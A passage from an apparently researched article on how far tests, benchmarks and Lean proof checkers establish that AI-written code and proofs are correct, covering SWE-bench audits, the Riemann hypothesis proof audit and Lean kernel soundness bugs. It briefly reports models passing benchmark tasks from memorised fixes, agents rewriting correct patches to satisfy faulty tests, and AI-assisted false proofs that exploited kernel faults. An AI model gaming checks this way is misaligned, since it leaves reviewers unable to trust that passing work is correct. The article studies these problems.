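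The gap is probably smaller for ordinary security flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes, and agents often repaired the code at the crash site. Even among the Codex patches that passed all the fuller checks, about 7% left part of the cause unfixed.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, but at least 16% of the 500 tasks have such faults.

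In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem can fail because it has no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a developer had fixed three problems with one mathematical function in a single change. The tests covered all three problems, but the task description covered only one.

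A model may pass such a task for reasons other than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to this setting from a later version of Django. Its training data evidently included material about the fix. All three models that OpenAI probed, each from a different company, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

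OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, models with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, so a high score does not show that faulty tests no longer affect the results.

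METR's study offers some evidence that false rejections are uncommon. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch rejected in only one task. The sample is small, but the result is compatible with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI looked only at tasks where models often failed, and a test that would reject some correct patches doesn't change the outcome for a patch that is wrong anyway.

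A test that rejects correct work mainly wastes the time of someone deciding whether to accept a patch. But an agent that sees the failure may also rewrite a good solution until it matches details that nobody asked for.

### Finding the gaps in a test suite

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects changes to a program. A tool makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If the tests still pass, they do not check the behaviour that changed. The membership function from the first section deletes a user when `(user.expires or 0) < today`, and its two tests cover a membership that ended yesterday and one that ends tomorrow. Both tests still pass if `<` is changed to `<=`, so neither covers a membership that ends today. They also pass if `or 0` is removed, so neither covers a user without an expiry date. Writing that missing test means asking what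 should happen to lifetime members, and the fault is then easy to find. But mutation testing only changes existing code, so it would not have revealed the thirty-day period in which lapsed members may renew, which was in neither the code nor the specification.

In property-based testing, someone writes a general rule and a program generates many inputs to try to break it. For the same function, a rule could be that the nightly run keeps a user exactly when the user has no expiry date or the date has not yet passed. The faulty version fails as soon as a generated database contains a lifetime member, but whoever writes the generator has to think to include one.

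As the first section explained, an agent's own tests can share its misreading of a task. An agent can also misread the existing code. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced 127 of 188 wrong patches by four open models to false statements in the models' reasoning. Statements about the existing code were false more than twice as often as statements about the requirements. When the researchers corrected a false statement just before the agent submitted its patch, the agent fixed the resulting fault in 89% of cases.

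Another way to find gaps is to write tests after looking at the patch. Yao and colleagues compared their audit with SWE-ABS, a system that strengthens a test suite in advance, partly by using mutants of the reference solution. On three benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught 9.9% of the faulty patches that the full audit had found. A reduced version of the audit, which examined a few patches per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. But the full audit had accepted about half of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected, and about half of those that the reduced audit rejected.

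### When a patch disagrees with the reference

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the correct results beforehand. PatchBench's comparison of output states is an example. Differential testing works well when the second version is a trustworthy reference solution, but a difference from the reference is not always an error.

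A patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. Suppose a task says to keep one copy of each number in the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The reference keeps the first copy and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. A patch that keeps the last copy returns 1, 3, 2, 4, which also does what the task says. Patches can also produce the same behaviour with different code. In one set of 177 correct patches that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 differed from the developers' code, and some of these changed a different part of the program. Yao and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier differential-testing study could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the diverging patches they reviewed. They could not determine whether most of the patches were right or wrong.

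Yao and colleagues describe the problem in terms of three sets of behaviour: what the tests check, what the task requires, and what the reference does. If the tests are fair and the reference is correct, then

$$B_{\text{tests}} \subseteq B_{\text{task}} \subseteq B_{\text{reference}}$$

The faults the tests miss lie in the part of $B_{\text{task}}$ outside $B_{\text{tests}}$. The part of $B_{\text{reference}}$ outside $B_{\text{task}}$ consists of choices the task left open, so a patch may differ there. The method therefore starts from the requirements. One model reads the task and the patch, and writes a test for a requirement that the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second model then decides whether the task requires the tested behaviour, without using the reference to infer requirements.

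One fault they found was in a patch to a small programming language. The patch was meant to let programs assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. With the list `a = [10, 20, 30]`, the instruction `a[::-1] = a` should reverse it and give `[30, 20, 10]`. But the patch copied the values one at a time into the same list it was reading from. It first wrote 10 over the 30 at the end, then later read that 10 where it should have read 30, so the result was `[10, 20, 10]`. The benchmark's tests only assigned values from a separate list, where this can't happen.

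The method still depends on a correct reference solution, and developers' fixes often need work before they can serve as one. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition used a reference solution that differed from the developers' change. During review, it often found subtle edge cases in the original fixes, and in one case an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Shen and colleagues discarded tasks where the developers' change had not removed the cause of the flaw.

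In everyday work there is usually no reference solution, since the agent is writing the first one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the old version instead. This shows what the patch changed, but a correct repair also has to change something, so someone who knows what the task requires must decide which differences are intended.

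## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A mathematical proof covers every case, while tests cover only a sample. However, people make mistakes in proofs and overlook mistakes in other people's. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that a computer normally does the checking.

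Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and more than 700 people have since contributed to Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

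On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read before deciding whether to believe it. About a day later the developers of Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct.

### Statement, proof, axioms and kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem double_add (a b : ℕ) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
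  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which is about all natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The second line is the proof. It uses `Nat.mul_add`, an earlier theorem that $k(m+n) = km + kn$ for all natural numbers. Substituting 2, $a$ and $b$ for $k$, $m$ and $n$ gives $2(a+b) = 2a + 2b$, and `.symm` swaps the two sides. The result matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. Without `.symm`, the sides would be in the wrong order and Lean would reject the proof, even though the equation would still be true.

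Lean accepts a proof only if it passes a check by a small program called the kernel. People rarely write out every step of a proof themselves. They use commands that search for the missing steps, or they ask an AI model to write the proof. These tools don't need to be reliable, because they only propose a proof, which the kernel then checks.

Each theorem rests on earlier ones, and the chain ends at axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets us treat equivalent objects, such as 1/2 and 2/4, as a single object, and the third lets us pick an element from any nonempty collection.

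Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and an auditor should always look at this list. If an author writes `sorry` in place of a missing step, for example, the gap appears as an extra axiom. The security company Trail of Bits built a very short false proof that Lean marked as checked, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The list for that proof contained one axiom beyond Lean's standard three, showing that the proof also relied on Lean's compiler.

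### What acceptance means

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the listed axioms by Lean's rules of logic. Unlike with tests, retries do not weaken this evidence if the kernel's false-pass rate is zero. But if the kernel has a fault, an agent that tries for long enough might find it.

The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a check's result to hold. For a theorem in Lean it contains the following:

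- **The logic.** Lean's rules and axioms must not lead to a contradiction, since anything follows from one. Hales points to a 1997 paper that translates between ordinary set theory and a close relative of Lean's logic. It suggests that Lean is about as safe as the set theory mathematicians already use, with some added assumptions about very large sets.
- **The kernel.** It must apply those rules without mistakes.
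- **What the kernel runs on.** This includes the compiler that turned it into machine code, the library that does its arithmetic, and the computer.
- **The tools around the kernel.** They must give it the whole proof and report its answer correctly.
- **The reading of the statement.** The formal statement must mean what people think it means.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. In a small example from De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a challenge file contains a definition of a number called `large` and a theorem that 37 is less than `large`, with `sorry` in place of the missing number and proof. A solution file supplies the number 38 and a proof. According to Lean's documentation (2026), if Comparator succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has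 been accepted by the kernel. This guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the solution cannot escape the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. If the user also turns on nanoda, a separately written kernel, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

### The audit of the Riemann proof

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and the code.

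Eight days earlier, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed four tests for judging such a release. They check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The audit of the Riemann proof used all four.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recorded the first day's results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, compiled without errors. Compiling a proof this long is difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to comment until Anthropic had lent him a machine with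 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Sutherland then checked the axioms and found that the proof used only the three standard ones. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official files. An altered copy could have changed the meaning of the statement without changing its text.

A program called `leanchecker` then replayed every module through the official kernel, without the tools that had built the proof. Sutherland also exported the whole proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes, so that other checkers could read it. The exported file contains only data, so it cannot run any code that might interfere with a checker. These were the results:

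| Checker | Relation to the official kernel | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `leanchecker` | The official kernel itself | Accepted all modules |
| nanoda | Written separately, in the language Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel closely | Accepted all modules, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it is sound | Accepted the export in just over three minutes |
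| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche | An older version could not read the proof, but con-ron had accepted it by the next day |

The older version of con-ron did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so it stopped without a verdict. An older version of con-leche did the same. The result in the table comes from a newer version.

The remaining step was to check that the theorem matched the accepted statement. A challenge file that imported only Mathlib contained five statements with `sorry` in place of their proofs, including Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche's statement-comparison mode confirmed that the code proved all five. On the evening of 20 November, the full Comparator run and the official kernel's check of the exported file were still in progress.

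The final result came at 13:55 UTC the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct and that the release had passed all four of Buzzard's tests. By then Comparator had confirmed the match, and the official kernel and several more independent checkers had accepted the exported proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code themselves and produced the same export file.

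### When the kernel was wrong

Many checkers were available partly because Lean's kernel had failed that summer. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people had found very few serious faults in the kernel over many years, until AI models became good at finding them.

In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a fault that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything. The fault could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat. According to the Lean release that fixed the fault on 22 July, Comparator was not affected.

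The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and the kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault.

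*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check in the kernel's code for one kind of data type. The logic was sound, but the kernel did not fully implement it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report and published a new release the same day. Comparator did not protect against this bug because it relies on the kernel.

Independent checkers helped less than hoped. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel had left out, but a week-old version of it still accepted the false proof because of a different fault, which its author had just fixed. The proof worked only because it exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design.

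In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, a rival of Lean, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Such cases appeared almost at once. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all those de Moura listed on 1 August. But the notes for an August Lean release describe another false proof that both kernels accepted. The same release fixed a memory fault and replaced an arithmetic library whose older versions could give wrong results, so the problems were not all in the kernel's code. Alpöge's proof uses this repaired version of Lean.

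Paulson's other criticism, that Lean's kernel contains the rules for complicated data types, is harder to answer. Isabelle builds such types outside its kernel from simpler principles. A mistake in that construction cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel still checks each step. Isabelle has had faults too, as Paulson says, but a smaller kernel leaves fewer places for them.

Lean's developers chose to prove a kernel correct. Con-leche, which Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is free of contradiction, provided set theory is. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says this rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not faults in the compiler or in the software that runs it. Con-ron reduces that risk by doing the same checking in a different programming language, whose compiler is unlikely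 to have the same faults.

However, these checkers are not fully independent. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a fault in the kernel could in principle undermine con-leche's guarantee. Claude also wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. Nanoda has neither link, so its agreement adds something even for someone who distrusts both the official kernel and con-leche. No one can quantify the chance that all the checkers are wrong about the Riemann proof, but a false proof would have had to pass every one of them.

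### Checking that the statement is the right one

The audit spared people from reading the 17 million lines, but somebody still had to read the statement. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is a short definition, which looks like this in ordinary notation:

$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \quad s \neq 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1.

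A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`, which depends on other definitions in Mathlib. Theorems already proved about it are good evidence that it is correct. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals $\pi^2/6$ at 2, which is the correct value, and a wrong definition would be unlikely to give it. Experts in number theory and in Lean had also reviewed the statement long before there was a proof.

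A wrong statement can also look right. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no one could prove it unless the checker had a fault. The danger is greater when a slip makes the statement too easy to prove. If someone restricts this one to positive numbers but types `a^n` instead of `c^n` at the end, the statement means only that adding a positive number to $a^n$ changes it. This has a very short proof, which the kernel would rightly accept.

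The Riemann release included further theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statements clause by clause, notes that the wording of these theorems comes from Alpöge's release, whereas the statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib. In two of the further theorems, the inequality must be strict. If `<` were `≤`, genuine zeros away from the line would count and the statement would be false. The Lean community's certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone relying on the other theorems should read their statements carefully.

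For less famous theorems, the match between the formal statement and the original is often much less certain. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, asked the Lean community to agree on formal statements of open problems in advance. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow thought an ordinary lemma from a new paper would be considerably harder to deal with, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem says the same thing as the lemma in the text.

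On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with new mathematical results, on which its models had worked for an average of three hours each. According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard writes that nobody has yet applied all four tests to many of the papers, although he has no reason to expect the papers to fail.

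OpenAI's release is a poor test of how much the Lean code helps. A sign error has led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. But about 55% of the papers in the release had no code, so if code made no difference, three separate errors would all fall among those papers with probability $0.55^3 \approx 0.17$. If the three papers share a single error, the retractions are even weaker evidence. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that the kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, provided the code covers that step.

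A paper's prose can also contain errors that its Lean code does not. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the two do not correspond. A valid Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it doesn't show whether a different written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can resolve the ambiguities in all mathematical prose, but this doesn't stop an expert from checking the meaning of one short statement.

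Sometimes even the statement is long. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them, and he thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. That is some evidence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a proof that every such group is on the list would not reveal an extra entry that doesn't belong.

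Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website's check of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### What 17 million lines leave unexplained

The Riemann proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians have so far learned little from it about why. Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary language, which is more than 250,000 pages long and unpublished, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), an article from the Chinese science news site 科学网. The number theorist James Maynard was inclined to believe the proof but expected its ideas to take time to understand, and Terence Tao warned that mathematicians would need a long time to digest it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in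 late November. Its rules require formal publication, followed by at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

Mathematicians want to know which ideas made the proof work and whether those ideas could solve other problems. A kernel can't show this, because it checks every step the same way and doesn't mark the important ones. Zador, a scientist who is not a mathematician, uses automatic analysis in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* to map the fields of mathematics that the proof draws on. He reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. In December the mathematician Jack Thorne spoke about the proof at Cambridge, to an audience that Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes as almost too big for the lecture theatre.

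Some mathematicians don't claim to know a theorem until they understand its proof. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people have to trust whoever wrote the checkers, but they don't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions, and con-leche can check it in less than four minutes on 64 threads, using about 50 gigabytes of memory.

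Someone who only wants to use a result has less need to understand its proof. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis would remove that condition even if no one could explain the proof.

### Why mathematics suits this method

The Riemann hypothesis was close to an ideal case for a proof checker. Its formal statement takes a few lines, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than 150 years. Experts had time to check the Lean version before any proof depended on it. People wanted a proof of exactly that statement, so the specification $S$ and the requirement $R$, in the notation of the first section, were practically the same. There were also no assumptions $W$ about the outside world that could be false.

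This advantage shrinks as statements get longer. Experts can agree on a few lines about the zeta function, but it seems nobody has yet checked all the definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but fear lasting damage if people try to formalise everything as quickly as possible. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has set up a public registry called Palomar that records the exact statement of each verified result, the libraries it depends on and reviewers' comments.

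Ordinary software rarely has an agreed statement of what should be proved about it. Someone has to write one, and the proof shows only that the software satisfies that statement.

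## Whether the formal specification says what was wanted

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use this example to show that a verifier can't catch a mismatch between the specification and the original request, because it isn't given the request. They also assembled 182 mismatched pairs of requests and specifications for the verification language Dafny, and in every case the code passed verification. These pairs come from a set designed to pass, so they don't show how common the problem is. They also cite a separate benchmark whose creators checked its specifications by hand and judged about one in ten too weak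 and another one in six a bad translation of the task.

### Preconditions, postconditions and axioms

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which states what the function then guarantees. For a function that removes the first item of a list, the precondition could be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result contains the other items in their original order. If the precondition is false, the specification does not restrict what the function does.

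Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, used AI agents to write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Parts of some histograms fell outside the chart, because matplotlib calculated the chart's limits from a simplified outline that left out some points. For a nonempty list $V$ of points, the postcondition requires the repaired code to return a box with

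$$x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max} \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in V$$

and with at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would do. The specification also covers the empty list, for which there is no box, so it needs no precondition.

The repaired code gets its points from a matplotlib function that the repair doesn't change. Verifying every such function and everything it calls would be impractical, so Ma and colleagues assume as an axiom that this function returns all the points in order when simplification is off. Unlike Lean's three standard axioms, this axiom is a claim about a particular piece of software. If the real function dropped a point, the proof would still be valid, but part of the histogram could be missing from the chart.

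### Five properties of a good specification

Ma and colleagues judge specifications by five properties, three of which come from earlier work. The membership-deletion function from the first section can illustrate them.

- **Admissible.** The precondition excludes no input that correct code must handle. If it required every user to have an expiry date, an agent could prove the version that deletes lifetime members correct.
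- **Sound.** Correct code can meet the specification. The company's original sentence was unsound, because it demanded deletion the day after expiry, and the company wanted to wait thirty days.
- **Complete.** No wrong code can meet it. A postcondition that says only that expired users are gone would accept a function that deletes everyone.
- **Resting on sound axioms.** Whatever it assumes about existing code is true, and it assumes nothing about the code that the task changes. An axiom that `db.delete` removes one record would be false if the real function also removed linked family accounts.
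- **Faithful.** It covers all the behaviour that the task requires. If the company had also asked for a warning email before each deletion, a perfect specification of the deletion alone would not be faithful.

### What a correct specification is worth

Ma and colleagues gave the 500 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions. They used three verification systems: Nagini, which checks Python code with added conditions; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. The hidden tests were those of the original benchmark.

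| What the agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
| --- | --- |
| The problem report and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The report, the code and the places to edit | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

AI auditors then checked the patches from the first row for behaviour that was wrong in the agent's patch but right in the developers' fix. After this audit, only 58.2% of the 500 tasks still counted as passed, a drop of 26.8 percentage points. That means about 32% of the patches that had passed the tests failed the audit, but the paper gives this share as 26.8%. An appendix also describes the audit as not yet run, although the main results table includes it.

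Ma and colleagues' 32% is far above the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark with a newer model. Ma and colleagues' auditors worked from specifications written by agents with access to the developers' fix, whereas Yao and colleagues did not use the fix to infer what a task required. Some of the 32% may therefore concern behaviour that was not requested in the problem report.

With a correct formal specification, the pass rate averaged 95.1%. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to edit. In the main results, the specification added 6.9 points beyond that. But in four repeated runs reported in an appendix, it added about four points. Agents with a Nagini specification averaged 96.5%, and agents that knew only where to edit averaged 92.3%.

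Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap between passing tests and being correct. When they also required a verified implementation that matched the patch, the pass rate with a formal specification fell by only 0.9 points, while an audit cut the rate for structured English from 97.8% to 80.0%. But no patch with a verified implementation went through that audit, so the comparison doesn't show how many of those patches the audit would have overturned.

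### Why the agent's own specifications did not help

In a separate experiment, the agent had to write only a specification and a small program that met it. Three AI auditors judged each specification, and on average 56% passed. The specifications failed most often on faithfulness, in 42.5% of cases, compared with 13.1% for soundness and less than 4% for each of the other three properties.

In one Django task, for example, entering an enormous year in a date form crashed the program with an overflow error. Django already had a fallback for ordinary invalid dates, which returned the numbers as text, and the agent used the same fallback for the new error. The agent's specification allowed either a valid date or the fallback, and the implementation passed verification on the first attempt. The developers' fix instead returns exactly `0-0-0` after an overflow, which the form rejects as invalid.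 The agent's patch returned the enormous year and failed the hidden tests. The specification didn't cover the returned text, so both programs met it, and no further proof against it could have distinguished them.

In that run, 69 of the 500 submissions had a verified implementation but a patch that failed the hidden tests. An audit of the specification would have given some warning. Over four runs with Nagini, 22.3% of patches failed the tests when the agent's own specification had failed the audit, compared with 2.1% when it had passed. The auditors saw neither the patch nor its test results. Hard tasks probably lead to both bad specifications and bad patches, but an auditor can still use the association to identify patches that are more likely to fail.

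### Three boundaries that no proof crosses

Ma and colleagues identify three places where their guarantee depends on something other than proof.

The intent behind the formal specifications comes from the problem report, the developers' tests and the developers' fix, but these can conflict. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the person who reported the problem said that a list of probability thresholds could begin with a number above 1, and suggested capping it at 1. The developers made the first value infinity instead, and the hidden tests require infinity. The formal specification follows the tests, so it rejects the suggested cap.

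Even when people agree on a fix, more than one specification of it may be acceptable. A one-line Django repair clears an object's identifier after the database deletes the object. The Velvet specification requires a cleared identifier and an unchanged count of deleted objects. The Nagini specification also requires that the code send only one deletion command and that the object keep its identifier if the database rejects the deletion. Both specifications passed every check that applied to them, although a program can satisfy Velvet's and violate Nagini's.

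The three systems cannot handle some changes because their specifications describe only the values a program computes. When Ma and colleagues extended the method to 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, they could not build formal versions of 22 tasks, most of which only moved or renamed code.

The researchers ran the existing library functions on generated inputs and compared the results with the axioms. They recorded 25.7 million observations and found no violation in any task they accepted. This testing was extensive, but it does not prove that the functions always satisfy the axioms.

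The verified code is usually not the code that runs in the repository. The researchers compared their own models with the repaired Python functions on nearly 188 million inputs and found no mismatches. For Lean and Velvet, they had to use an AI agent's Python translation, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee. Three AI judges decided whether the verified program and the patch did the same thing in the agent's submissions, and rejected 24 of 4,987.

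AI auditors also decided whether the reference specifications matched the tasks. The researchers inspected some tasks by hand and found them correct, but say checking them all this way would not be feasible. The auditors who judged the agent's specifications in the separate experiment could see the developers' fix, which does not exist when an agent is doing new work. Since the experiments, the researchers have changed at least one clause in 447 of the 500 reference specifications that the agent received in the Nagini runs.

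### What the lean-zip proofs left out

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. In April 2026 a blogger tested it and described the results in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of the main theorems says that, for any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

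This theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so the other theorems about the compression method matter too. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or hostile files from elsewhere.

The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that knowing about the proofs would not discourage the tester, and had a Claude agent look for faults. In about 105 million automated runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the unverified code for opening zip archives. That code used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. The other was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

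The first fault came from a gap in the specification, and the second from a false assumption in the trusted base. Neither made the theorems false. The blogger compares the result with an earlier study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation steps.

Summaries can easily omit such limits. In slides from June, the Lean (2026) project wrote that an AI had "proved the code correct", above a theorem about compressing and decompressing. An auditor who reads such a claim should ask which parts of the program the theorems cover.

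### Checking a specification against the request

Amster and colleagues propose a way to check whether a formal specification matches the request. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item of an array, but the specification described removing the last item, and the translation made the mistake easy to see.

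The method's score is the average of the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of bad ones it rejected. Across four formal languages it scored 88% to 93%, while a single model given both texts scored 80% to 84%, or 83% to 89% with the same list of hints. The method missed more bad specifications when the first model was also given the request, which supports keeping the two steps separate. The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, but that judge was tested only in a version of the method that also gave it the formal text. All the specifications were short, and many of the mistakes were easy to spot.

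A model that sees the code while writing the specification can also copy the code's errors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, 2026) gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and the original tasks, without saying that the programs were wrong. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. When GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications, 33 of the incorrect programs passed verification, 27 of them because the specification repeated the program's mistake.

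Under 4% of incorrect programs passed, but only 25% of correct programs did. If 60% of programs are correct, a pass raises the probability that a program is correct to about 91%. A pass is therefore strong evidence of correctness, but a failed proof is only weak evidence of an error, because most correct programs also fail. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, so these rates may understate what they can do.

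### Rules that nobody wrote down

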